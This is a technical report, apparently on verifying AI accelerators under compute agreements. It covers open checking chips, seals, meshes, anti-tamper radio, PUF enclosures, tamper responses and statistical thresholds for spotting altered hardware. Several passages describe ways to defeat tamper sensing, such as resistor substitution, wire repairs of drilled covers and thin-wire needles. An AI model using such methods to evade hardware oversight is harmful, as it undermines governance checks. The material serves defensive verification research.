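Disclosing a GPU's layout files would reveal the foundry's standard cells as well as the manufacturer's own secrets. Even for their research chips, Puschner and colleagues published only reduced design files with anonymized cell libraries. A manufacturer might let inspectors compare images with the full files on its own premises, but the inspectors would need a way to confirm that these were the files it had sent to the foundry.

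Petrie and Aarne would avoid much of this by putting the compliance checks on a small separate processor with an open design, which anyone could study and compare with scans of randomly selected chips. The Bochum results suggest that this is realistic for a chip of about a square millimetre made on an older manufacturing process. Imaging such a chip would take a day or two. An older process might be acceptable because performance matters less for this chip than for a GPU.

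They also suggest using an FPGA for some or all of the checks. An FPGA consists largely of repeated blocks, so an irregularity should be easier to see. Its owner can also load different configurations that do the same job, which makes it hard for an attacker at the foundry to know where to put a Trojan. But Krachenfels and colleagues point out that an FPGA's physical layout is the same whatever its configuration. An electron microscope could confirm that the silicon is genuine but couldn't show what the chip is programmed to do, so the verifier would have to check the configuration separately, for instance by laser imaging.

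Petrie and Aarne also suggest an approach that relies less on imaging. Three processors from different manufacturers would run the same checks, and the device would act on any result that at least two of them produced, so one altered processor could not determine the outcome by itself.

An open checking chip does not reveal the design of the GPU beside it. Petrie and Aarne propose placing the chip on the only path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator, so that the verifier can treat the GPU as a black box. The verifier would then need the GPU's design files less, but would have to trust that nobody had added a second path around the chip.

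## Seals, enclosures and keys derived from physical structure

A cut wire inside a GPU barely changes anything an inspector can measure from outside, but an attacker has to remove the cooling plate, open the lid and reach the silicon to make that cut. Seals and enclosures detect this access without having to detect the alteration itself, and they work between inspections.

Like a reference record, these protections don't help against a malicious chip that was already there when they were put in place. A broken seal shows only that somebody got in, so the inspector still needs measurements or images to find out what they did.

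Tamper-evident protection leaves a trace of an intrusion that someone can find later. Tamper-responsive protection detects an intrusion as it happens and responds, usually by erasing secret keys.

### Seals

A seal is a part that an intruder has to damage to get past. A plain numbered seal is a weak defence because an attacker can break it and fit a copy. A unique seal contains a random pattern, such as particles scattered through clear resin, that even the seal's manufacturer would struggle to reproduce. The inspector photographs the pattern when applying the seal and checks it against the photograph on the next visit.

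The resin that fills many security devices can serve the same purpose. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, point out that the mix of particles would look different if an attacker dug out the resin and replaced it.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using the kinds of seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Data centres usually have cameras already, but a verifier would need to know that the owner had not edited the footage. Some seals from the Cold War can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think that defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide. Seals are therefore better suited to preventing large-scale cheating than to protecting a single machine that holds a valuable key.

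### Conductive meshes

A mesh is a dense pattern of thin conducting tracks around the protected hardware. Drilling through it cuts a track, and a monitoring circuit inside detects the break. The spacing of the tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh is sure to detect. If the tracks and the gaps between them are each 0.1 millimetres wide, a 0.3-millimetre drill always cuts completely through at least one track.

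Immler and colleagues describe two commercial enclosures for cryptographic modules, small computers that store keys and encrypt data. IBM wrapped its module in a flexible plastic envelope with four layers of tracks, at most 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer. The layout varied between devices, so an attacker could not study one module and know where to drill into another. HP's simpler Atalla module had tracks a millimetre wide and two covers pressed against the circuit board, so that prying the covers apart opened electrical contacts.

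Both modules measured resistance, so an attacker can measure a track, connect a resistor of the same value in its place, and then cut the track without changing the reading. Measuring the capacitance between tracks makes this much harder because the values are tiny and depend on nearby objects as well as on the tracks.

### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh has to surround whatever it protects, which is awkward for a whole server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) instead used two antennas inside the metal case. One transmits a signal, and the other receives it after it bounces off the walls and components. An object that enters the case changes some of these paths.

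The system measures the strength of the received signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz. If the reference record gives an amplitude of a at one frequency and the new reading is b, the deviation works out as:

d = (a − b)² / (a² + b²)

This is 0 when the two are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. The system averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

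The researchers tested the system on an ordinary Dell server, not an AI machine. A robot lowered needles through holes drilled in the lid. For ten days, it repeatedly inserted a needle 1 millimetre wide to a depth of 40 millimetres while the processors alternated between idling and full load. Before the test, the system had taken 300 readings of the undisturbed server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

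With the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms, a laboratory network analyser detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108. The researchers chose the threshold to fit the readings from those same ten days, so a longer test on other servers might well have produced false alarms.

The 117 positions also came from the part of the server that the antennas covered well, and about 50 other accessible positions were outside it. In an empty metal box, the system could detect needles as thin as 0.1 millimetres at a depth of 16 millimetres, but a 0.3-millimetre needle had little effect until it was about 10 millimetres inside. The space beside the walls is therefore poorly protected, and the underside of a circuit board mounted close to the bottom of the case probably is too. Staat and colleagues suggest that an attacker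 could use a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire, which would disturb the radio waves less.

Fans are another difficulty because they move constantly. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, measured their effect in a desktop computer, inserting a 0.3-millimetre needle 20 millimetres deep at 250 positions. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors, which software can switch individually between two states, and looked for a setting that minimised the fan's influence.

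| Reflector setting | Fan when threshold was set | Fan during test | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | off | off | 0% | 23.8% |
| Random | off | on | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random | on | on | 0% | 77.0% |
| Tuned | off | off | 0% | 24.8% |
| Tuned | off | on | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Tuned | on | on | 0% | 22.8% |

Tuning the panel almost removed the effect of the fan, but the system still missed at least a fifth of the needles. These tests used a band only 20 MHz wide, because a system that transmits across 7 GHz may break radio regulations. With the full 7 GHz and the reflectors in one fixed setting, the system missed none. A liquid-cooled tray with no fans should be an easier environment, but neither study tested one.

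The panel also makes the system harder to deceive. An attacker who knows exactly how a needle changes the signal could transmit a correction that cancels the change. If the panel's setting is secret, the attacker does not know which correction to send.

### A key that depends on the enclosure

A conventional mesh protects a key stored in memory, and the monitoring circuit has to erase that key when it detects an attack. Another approach avoids storing the key. Each time the device starts, it calculates the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure, which acts as a physically unclonable function (PUF).

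Immler and colleagues built such an enclosure from ordinary flexible circuit board. Their earlier envelope, B-TREPID, had needed a custom manufacturing process. They made 115 of the new covers, each 14 centimetres square, and tested them with a small microcontroller board. Each cover has two layers of 16 electrodes that cross each other, with a grounded shield on either side.

Capacitance at the crossings is about 50 picofarads, and the part that varies randomly from one cover to the next is roughly a thousand times smaller. To isolate that part, the circuit drives two neighbouring electrodes with opposite sine waves and measures the current in an electrode that crosses both. Equal capacitances would make the currents cancel, so the current that remains is proportional to the difference between them. With eight pairs of driven electrodes and 16 receiving ones, the circuit obtains 128 such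 differences, then subtracts the average of each group to remove most of the effect of temperature.

At the factory, the device divides the range of possible differences into 40 intervals, each 6.6 femtofarads wide (a femtofarad is a thousandth of a picofarad), and converts each difference into a symbol for the interval it falls into. It derives the key from the 128 symbols, uses it to encrypt its firmware or other secrets, and then deletes the key.

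Later readings always differ slightly from the originals, so the device also stores how far each original reading was from the middle of its interval. At the next start it subtracts this offset from the new reading. If the cover has not changed, every value lands near the middle again, with a margin of 3.3 femtofarads on each side. The stored offsets show where a reading lay within its interval, but not which interval, so they are of little use to a thief.

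An error-correcting code then uses stored redundant information to correct the few symbols that are still wrong. In tests between −20°C and +60°C, temperature changes usually caused fewer than five errors among the 128 symbols.

A hole causes many more errors. Cutting one driven electrode spoils 16 readings, and cutting one receiving electrode spoils eight. A 0.3-millimetre hole cuts at least one of each, and the two share one reading, so at least 23 readings are wrong, which is more than the code can repair. Immler and colleagues estimate that each symbol contains at least 3.46 bits of unpredictable information, so an attacker would have to guess about 80 bits, or search some 10²⁴ combinations. The attacker can't steal the missing information from elsewhere, because it existed only in the structure that the drill destroyed.

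Skilled repairs weaken this protection. The researchers drilled a 5-millimetre hole, large enough to hold an electromagnetic probe over a chip, and reconnected the four severed electrodes with fine copper wire. Only 18 readings were then wrong. At 3.46 bits each, they left about 62 bits unknown, which a determined attacker might be able to search. After the researchers repaired a 0.3-millimetre hole, only eight readings were wrong, leaving about 28 bits, which an ordinary computer could search quickly. In both cases a separate check of the total capacitance would have raised an alarm, unless the attacker had disabled the circuit that performs it.

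Some test conditions favoured the attacker. For the larger hole, the team exposed the chip and repaired one layer of electrodes before fitting the cover. Other conditions make the results less certain. The team used only one cover for each attack, so it could not calculate the rate of missed attacks, and it had not yet chosen an error-correcting code.

Any enclosure that derives a key in this way faces what *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls a dilemma. An error-correcting code that corrects more errors lets the device start reliably in hot and cold weather, but it also lets an attacker do more damage to the enclosure before the key is lost.

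### Recording an intrusion or reacting to it

The protection a verifier needs depends on how quickly cheating would do harm. According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper-evident enclosures are enough if inspectors can visit and nobody has to stop misuse immediately. They would probably be quicker to develop, because they need neither a battery nor a means of destroying anything. But if the owner has promised that an accelerator will obey certain rules, finding evidence of tampering six months later does not enforce that promise.

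A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect tampering even when the machine is switched off, which normally requires a battery. IBM's older module lost its keys if the battery ran out. Its monitoring circuit ran from the time it left the factory, so heat and vibration could trigger it during transport. Immler and colleagues report that suppliers typically sent such devices by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

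A PUF needs no battery because an attack on an unpowered device still destroys the key. However, it is slower than active sensors. The cover described above takes about 0.4 seconds to produce a low-noise reading, and Petrie and Aarne warn that generating a key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in around a millisecond. An attacker might use that time to read a key already in use. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) therefore describes designs that combine a PUF with faster sensing while the device is running.

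Losing a key does not necessarily stop an accelerator from working either. The chip would have to depend on something encrypted with that key, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee could leak an unencrypted copy, which might then work on every accelerator of that type. They list more drastic responses:

- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage surge through the chip, which would be possible to retrofit.
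- The manufacturer could build in thousands of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently, and design the chip to fail once they are connected.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns intensely when ignited, could destroy parts of the chip's surface.

Accidental disablement then becomes expensive. If each enclosure triggered falsely once a century on average, an owner of 100,000 enclosed accelerators would lose about 1,000 of them a year. If the enclosure erased only its attestation key, the accelerator would instead need an inspection and a new key. The verifier would notice the erasure because the accelerator could no longer sign its regular "all OK" message.

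Owners might also fear that a foreign government would deliberately disable their accelerators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an enclosure around the accelerator and a checking processor. The tamper response is entirely separate from that processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### What a level 4 certificate means

The best-known test of such enclosures is FIPS 140, the US government's four-level standard for cryptographic modules. According to Staat and colleagues, devices at level 3 and above must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. Level 4 also requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, as well as protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

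The certificate is only a rough guide to physical strength. HP obtained both level 3 and level 4 certificates for its Atalla module, and the only apparent difference Immler and colleagues found between the two versions was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. The HP module's tracks were much coarser than those in IBM's level 4 envelope.

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines, none of them AI accelerators. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates the IBM 4770 module at level 4 under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, with an end date of 21 September 2026, and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists the same date for the 4769. NIST's transition rules move all FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after that date.

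It is unclear whether any product now holds level 4 under the replacement, FIPS 140-3. In May, Utimaco (2026) announced a FIPS 140-3 level 3 certificate for one of its security modules. The IBM enclosures are as strong as they were before September, but a treaty or contract that required a current level 4 certificate might leave a buyer with few or no products to choose from.

### Getting heat through the boundary

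Cryptographic modules are small and run fairly cool. IBM specified its 4765 module for ambient temperatures between 10°C and 35°C. NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and Rubin can draw nearly twice that.

Petrie and Aarne consider placing the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Existing covers are unsuitable. The one Immler and colleagues made is 243 micrometres thick, and more than half of that is plastic and adhesive. At a typical conductivity for such materials, a heat flow of 1,200 watts through the cover over the area of two large dies would make the chip more than 400°C hotter than the plate. Spreading the heat over a larger lid would reduce this difference, but not nearly enough.

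The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure too. In a liquid-cooled machine, pipes would pass through the boundary, and each opening would need its own protection. The coolant inside could also circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensing could detect damage to the foam. These are proposals, and neither the foam nor the pipe openings have test results like those for meshes and needles.

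### Enclosing a chip, a tray or a rack

A chip-sized enclosure protects the smallest area, and a manufacturer can add it before many people have handled the accelerator. An attacker would probably need an instrument such as a focused ion beam to get past it. But the enclosure leaves the voltage regulators, network card and management controller outside, so the chip would have to encrypt the data it sends, and inspectors would still have to check those parts by other means.

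A tray or rack enclosure covers these parts too. It is probably also faster to develop, since it can follow the standard dimensions of server equipment and depends less on the design of each accelerator. But one successful break-in exposes every accelerator inside, and the larger surface has more places for a flaw.

Maintenance is the bigger problem. If each GPU has a 5% chance per year of needing a repair by hand, the chance that at least one does is about 19% for a Rubin tray with four GPUs and about 98% for a rack with 72, without counting the other components. An owner could include spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's racks, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in the grids that Google uses for its own accelerators, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

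If a repair requires opening the enclosure, a radio system can take a new reference measurement afterwards, but a conventional security mesh cannot be opened and sealed again. Immler and colleagues say that a device with their cover could generate a new key in the field if the old readings drifted with age. As with delta certificates, the verifier has to control the generation of new keys, or the owner could drill through the cover and register the damaged cover as the new reference.

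A reasonable compromise for a tray might be to leave the plug-in network and management modules outside the sealed compartment, where technicians can reach them, and to protect those modules with unique seals and signed identities. A verifier would then have to attend only repairs to the GPUs and their power supply, which are rarer.

### Prototypes for AI hardware

Work on accelerators themselves is at an early stage. In a job advertisement for TamperSec, jonathan h describes enclosures meant to stop attackers from modifying AI chips, stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms. A speaker at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented research on using readily available products to destroy a GPU when a tamper sensor triggers, and suggested that manufacturers could package the sensor and the destructive mechanism with the chip. Neither source provides evidence that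 an enclosure on a hot, running accelerator can distinguish attacks from normal operation over several years.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which the MIRI proposal also draws on, calls for shielded rack enclosures around systems that process protected models. The enclosures are meant to contain electromagnetic emissions, and shielding alone would not reveal that somebody had opened the rack.

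How well an enclosure would protect against a state is hard to judge, partly because manufacturers keep their designs secret. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current IBM and Private Machines devices, although researchers broke an older IBM module. They think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost of defeating each additional device. This cost matters a great deal to a verifier. If each accelerator took a specialist team a week to open undetected, a state could extract a few keys but would struggle to alter the thousands of accelerators in a large data centre.

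## Setting a tolerance band for manufacturing variation

Impedance curves and power traces are harder to judge than a broken seal because they never match the reference record exactly, even if nobody has touched the accelerator. The inspector therefore has to decide in advance how wide to make the tolerance band.

The most detailed rules for setting the band come from tests on small circuit boards and programmable chips. Researchers have also compared the speed, clock frequency and power of thousands of data-centre GPUs, but their aim was to improve performance rather than to find altered parts.

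### Why two genuine units differ

Transistors vary slightly in manufacture, even between dies of the same design. According to *GEM* (2026), a paper on dividing AI work among GPUs, these differences affect how fast each die can run and how much current it leaks. Parts on the board vary too. A capacitor labelled 10 microfarads may legitimately measure anything from 9 to 11. If its capacitance is 10% above its label, its resonance frequency falls by about 5%, so a feature expected at 100 MHz appears at about 95 MHz. Impurities in the board material can also move the curve. A manufacturer may also approve several makers for the same part.

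Performance varies widely between data-centre GPUs of the same model. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports measurements from five large computing centres, each with a single GPU model, where performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22%. In *PRISM* (2025), Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs in Meta's data centres, from the V100 to the H200. The time varied between units by 1.64% to 14.04%, depending on the test and the GPU model. Clock frequencies on the A100s differed by about 500 MHz, which corresponded to a 140-watt difference in power.

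Some of this variation comes from conditions in the data centre. When Golden and colleagues ran one test 1,000 times, temperature limits accounted for 76% of the changes in clock frequency. An inspector can reduce this effect by locking the clock and controlling the temperature, but differences in the silicon remain. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) compared four A100s in the front row of one machine, where heat from other GPUs should not have affected them. The four still took different amounts of time to switch between the same clock frequencies.

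An inspector cannot use these figures to set the width of the band for an impedance curve, because a GPU that is 5% slower than its neighbour could have an almost identical power network or a very different one. *ClusterBench* (2026) points out that studies of this kind have used whole applications, and that nobody has yet done one using tests of individual components.

### Comparing curves that have shifted

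The simplest way to compare two curves is to subtract one from the other at each frequency, but this works badly if a peak has moved. Suppose one genuine board has a narrow peak at 100 MHz and another has the same peak at 95 MHz. Subtraction gives a large difference at both frequencies, although the curves have the same shape. Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues found in *Silicon Echoes* (2023) that manufacturing variation tends to shift a curve while leaving its overall pattern similar.

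The Fréchet distance handles this better. It is the length of the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog walk along two curves, one on each, when either can slow down. Whoever reaches the peak first waits for the other, and they climb it together, so the leash has to cover only the sideways shift of 5 MHz, not the height of the peak. The leash must still be long enough for the moment when they are farthest apart, so one large deviation can determine the whole score. *PDNPulse* uses this distance after taking the logarithm of the impedance, because otherwise the high-frequency part of the curve would dominate.

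Mosavirik and colleagues used dynamic time warping, a method engineers developed for speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. Software pairs the readings on one curve with those on the other, in order. It can pair one reading with several, which stretches or compresses parts of the curve. It uses the pairing with the smallest total difference, and that total is the distance between the curves. The two peaks are paired with each other and add almost nothing to the distance, but many small deviations can add up to a large one.

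This tolerance can also help an attacker. Replacing a capacitor moves a peak too, so a method that ignored every shift would miss the replacement. The inspector can limit how far apart two paired readings may be, or examine only a narrow range of frequencies. Safa and colleagues used a narrow range when they compared a board with a simulation of its design. For an expected resonance at 234 MHz, they used only the readings from 222 to 246 MHz. If a peak moved outside that range, the warping would have nothing to pair it with. This probably explains why their scores jumped from tens to over a thousand when several capacitors were missing.

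The same scores show that a threshold for one design may be useless for another. An unaltered board with nine capacitors scored 212 against its own simulation, while a board with seven capacitors scored only 60 against the simulation for five. A threshold high enough to accept the first board would also have accepted the second, despite its two extra capacitors.

### Two rules for the threshold

Both teams first measure several genuine units under the same conditions and calculate the distance between every pair. They use these distances, which show how much genuine units differ, to set a threshold. To check a suspect unit, the inspector measures it in the same way and compares its distance from each genuine unit with the threshold.

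Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at the mean of the genuine distances plus three standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their mean. If the genuine distances had a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold would be 35, and a suspect board at a distance of 48 would count as an anomaly.

A board with several contact points has many curves, so the team also has to combine many distances into one. On the desktop motherboard, which had 21 curves, the different transistor mainly affected the six that involved the nearest contact point. Averaging over all 21 would dilute its effect. Using only the largest distance would preserve it, but a single bad measurement could cause a false alarm. Zhu and colleagues allow either method.

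*Silicon Echoes* sets the threshold at the largest distance between any two genuine units. A suspect chip counts as altered if most of its distances from the reference chips are above the threshold, and as genuine if most are below it. A tie gives no decision.

Mosavirik and colleagues tried this comparison on three copies of their FPGA board, measuring each with a clean encryption circuit and again with the largest of their inactive Trojans added. They compared only the phase of the reflected signal, meaning its timing within each cycle, because manufacturing variation affected phase less than strength. From 1.65 to 1.7 GHz, the distance between two boards was larger when one contained the Trojan than when both were clean.

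The result is encouraging because the Trojan's effect was larger than the differences between the boards. But three boards give only three genuine distances, and the team had no fourth board on which to test the threshold. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often the rule would flag a genuine chip.

As the certifier measures more genuine units, the mean and standard deviation stabilize, so the *PDNPulse* threshold becomes more reliable. With each added unit, the largest distance can only stay the same or grow, so the *Silicon Echoes* threshold becomes more lenient, which means fewer false alarms but more misses.

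One odd reference unit could also set the *Silicon Echoes* threshold by itself. Zhu and colleagues found an odd unit among their altered Arduino boards. Its curve was surprisingly different from those of four others with the same design, for no reason they could see. They suspect a manufacturing flaw, and say their method has difficulty telling flaws from tampering. If a genuine reference board had a flaw like this, it could raise the threshold so much that many altered boards would pass. Zhu and colleagues' rule is less exposed, but an outlier would still raise both the mean and the standard deviation.

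An altered unit in the reference set would do similar damage. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies this problem for general data rather than hardware. It finds that contamination usually makes a test raise too few alarms, which is a good reason to dissect some of the reference units after measuring them.

Neither rule guarantees a particular false-alarm rate, but a statistical method called conformal testing does. The certifier gives each genuine unit a single score, such as its distance from the average curve of a separate group of genuine units. The inspector scores the suspect the same way and ranks it among the scored genuine units. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) explains how to turn this rank into a probability. If the suspect is genuine and comes from the same population as the n units it is ranked against, it is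 equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that it has the highest score is therefore 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution.

With three reference units, the chance of a false alarm is 25%. To keep it at 1%, the certifier needs at least 99 reference units, and for 0.1% they need 999. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) calls this limit a serious weakness when data are scarce, and suggests ways to use the same data for both training and calibration. For an expensive accelerator, the number of genuine units available to measure may well determine which false-alarm rates a certifier can promise.

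### When genuine units come in batches

These rules all assume that the reference units represent the whole population, which is often untrue if the manufacturer changes a part or a process. Zhu and colleagues tested three genuine PYNQ-Z2 boards, two with FPGAs from week 33 of 2020 and one with an FPGA from week 21. The third board differed more from the other two than one of those two did from a board with a recycled FPGA, so no single threshold could accept all the genuine boards and reject the altered one.

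The same problem arises with the two motherboard production lines, whose legitimate boards differed in one transistor. If a certifier took reference boards from only one line, inspectors would flag every board from the other. If the certifier instead widened the band to include both, an attacker could replace one transistor with the other without triggering an alarm.

Boards from different batches can look identical. Zhu and colleagues bought 13 Arduino-compatible boards from the manufacturer Elegoo that looked the same, but the boards' impedance curves formed two groups. The team inferred that the groups contained parts from different vendors or with different specifications. A certifier of accelerators should therefore look for clusters in the measurements, even if the manufacturer says only one version exists.

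The team solves this by keeping separate references for each batch and using k-nearest neighbours. The software calculates the distance from the suspect board to every reference board, finds the closest three, and assigns the suspect to whichever group has the most boards among them. They tested this on the 39 Arduino-type boards, split into four groups: the official boards, another maker's boards and the two Elegoo batches. They repeated the test 500 times with randomly chosen reference boards and contact points. Accuracy exceeded 99.8% with two contact points and reached 100% with three contact points and four reference boards per group.

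Zhu and colleagues say this method would also solve the problem with the PYNQ-Z2, but they had only three genuine boards of that type. One of the batches had a single board, so they could not have measured the normal variation within it.

The inspector also has to check that the suspect board is close enough to its assigned group, using a maximum distance set separately for each batch. A board with a new kind of alteration still has three nearest neighbours, so the software would assign it to a known group even if it resembled none of them.

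The number of reference units needed grows quickly with the number of approved parts. If an accelerator can have memory from three suppliers, regulators from three makers and circuit boards from two, there are 18 possible combinations. Four reference units for each combination would take 72 accelerators, and a conformal test with a 1% false-alarm rate would need at least 99 for each, or 1,782 in total. The certifier could avoid some of this work by testing the parts separately, for example with contact points that respond to the regulators but hardly at all to the memory.

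Separate references also give a dishonest prover more patterns to imitate. The certifier should record which batch each accelerator belongs to, so an inspector compares it only with that batch's reference. Otherwise the prover could replace a certified part with a different approved part, or make an altered unit resemble whichever batch it was closest to.

New batches need new reference measurements. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) say in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* that their power-based test for microcontrollers needs fresh measurements of genuine devices whenever a new variant appears or the firmware or measuring equipment changes. If an accelerator's suppliers change during production, certification would have to continue for as long as the factory makes it.

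### How many false alarms to expect

If the distances between genuine units follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. A test with that threshold would flag about 135 of 100,000 genuine accelerators, and about 386 in the fleet of 286,212 H100s that Golden and colleagues mention.

Extra tests add false alarms. Suppose an inspector runs ten independent tests and flags an accelerator if it fails any of them. The chance that a genuine unit passes all ten is 0.99865¹⁰, or about 98.66%, so the inspector would falsely flag about 1,340 of every 100,000 genuine units. To bring that number back to 135, the inspector would have to raise each threshold to about 3.64 standard deviations, which would let more small alterations through.

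This matters for impedance measurements because full coverage of a server tray could require hundreds of curves. With 200 independent curves and a three-standard-deviation threshold for each, about 24% of genuine trays would fail at least one test. Curves from the same board are related, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the inspector still has to allow for the number of curves, and for the number of frequencies within each curve. *ChipletQuake*, by Monfared and colleagues, sets one of its limits separately at each frequency, with a 1% significance level. Over 100 frequencies, an unaltered chip would exceed such a limit about once on average.

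The 0.135% figure also depends on assumptions that a small experiment cannot confirm. Distances cannot fall below zero and may have a long tail of high values, which would put more genuine units above the threshold. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, a three-standard-deviation threshold guarantees only that at most 10% of genuine units exceed it.

Small samples raise the false-alarm rate further, because the certifier has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from them. With five independent, normally distributed scores, the expected false-alarm rate is about 2.6%, 19 times the nominal rate. With 30, it is about 0.3%. Comparing boards in pairs does not avoid this problem. Five boards give ten distances, but each board contributes to four of them, so the ten distances contain less information than ten independent measurements would.

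A certifier needs to test many genuine units to show that false alarms are rare. Suppose they test five genuine units that were not used to set the threshold, and none fails. If the true false-alarm rate were 45%, this result would still have a 5% chance of occurring, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The certifier can therefore say, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 45%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 genuine units without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995.

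*PDNPulse* reports perfect results, but for most designs it tested only three to five genuine boards, and it did not set a threshold on some of them and then try it on others. The results show that the alterations had large effects compared with the variation among those boards, but they do not rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. They also do not rule out frequent misses, since detecting all of five altered boards is compatible with missing up to 45% of such boards.

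If tampering is rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 accelerators are altered and a test detects nine of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.135%, it also flags about 135 genuine units, so only one in 16 flagged accelerators is altered. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes how to control this rate when testing many items at once. It also notes that the results are not independent if every item is compared with the same reference set. If the certifier chose, by chance, reference units that were unusually alike, false alarms would be too frequent throughout the fleet.

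Repeating the measurement can remove false alarms caused by noise or a badly placed probe, but a genuine accelerator with an unusual capacitor will fail every time. The second test should therefore use different evidence, such as an X-ray of the area that seems to have changed.

### Choosing between false alarms and misses

The threshold depends on how large an alteration the inspector wants to detect. The following table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that an alteration adds a fixed amount to the score. "SD" is the standard deviation of scores among genuine units.

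| Threshold above the genuine mean | False alarms per 100,000 genuine units | Misses if the alteration adds 2 SD | Misses if it adds 4 SD | Misses if it adds 6 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD | 2,275 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 SD | 135 | 84% | 16% | 0.13% |
| 4 SD | 3 | 98% | 50% | 2.3% |

Any of these thresholds works fairly well for an alteration that adds 6 SD, but none does for one that adds 2 SD. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 SD would avoid about 2,140 false alarms, but the test would then miss most of these small alterations.

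Thummala and colleagues measured this trade-off on a small microcontroller. They trained a neural network on 1,600 power traces from the original firmware and used another 400 to set the threshold. They then loaded firmware altered to include several malicious functions. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the network detected 93.2% of the traces from the altered firmware, and at 5% it detected 97.1%.

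Detection rates differed greatly between alterations. The network detected almost every trace with an added delay at both the 1% and 5% thresholds. When the firmware changed only one bit of each encrypted output, it detected 53% of traces at the 1% threshold and 70% at the 5% threshold. It detected none of the traces from firmware with a hidden command, and no threshold would have helped, because the test program never used that command and so the altered code did not run.

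All the traces came from one microcontroller in one session, so the rates don't include manufacturing variation. They are rates per trace, not per device. The 1% setting also depends on only the four highest scores among the 400 genuine traces. The same threshold could perform much worse on a second microcontroller of the same model.

Manufacturing variation does not necessarily hide a large alteration. Zhu and colleagues simulated their custom board with different component tolerances to test whether they could still detect an added microcontroller. Detection remained good when component values varied by up to 20% and acceptable at 50%. However, the board's power network was far simpler than an accelerator's.

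### Why a record for each unit allows a narrower band

A per-unit record helps because, without one, the tolerance band must allow for variation between genuine accelerators. Suppose that a reading varies between genuine accelerators with a standard deviation of 5%, and that repeated readings of the same accelerator have a standard deviation of 1%. If the certifier knows only the average for the design, the standard deviation for a comparison with it is √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1%, because the squares of independent standard deviations add. A three-standard-deviation band then extends 15.3% either side of the average.

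When a unit is compared with its own record, the 5% variation between units cancels out. The old and new readings both contain measurement error, so the standard deviation of their difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4%, and the band extends to only 4.2%. At the same false-alarm rate, the per-design test would miss an alteration that changes the reading by 8% about 92% of the time, while the per-unit test would miss it about 0.4% of the time. The per-unit band is narrower whenever measurement error is smaller than the variation between units.

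Data-centre GPUs seem to differ from one another more than a single GPU varies between runs, at least in speed. Golden and colleagues found a spread of 1.64% to 14.04% between GPUs, but only 0.98% to 6.46% when they ran the same calculation 1,000 times on one GPU. These figures probably understate the difference, because they used each GPU's median time to compare GPUs but individual runs to measure the spread on one GPU. An inspector could reduce the single-GPU spread further by averaging many runs.

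The differences between GPUs also seem to persist. In *GEM*, the same GPUs in a machine remained the fastest and slowest as the amount of work changed. *PAL* (2024), a paper on scheduling jobs on GPU clusters, reports that variation was consistent across times of day and days of the week. But an inspection might come two years after certification, so a per-unit band has to allow for ageing over a much longer period.

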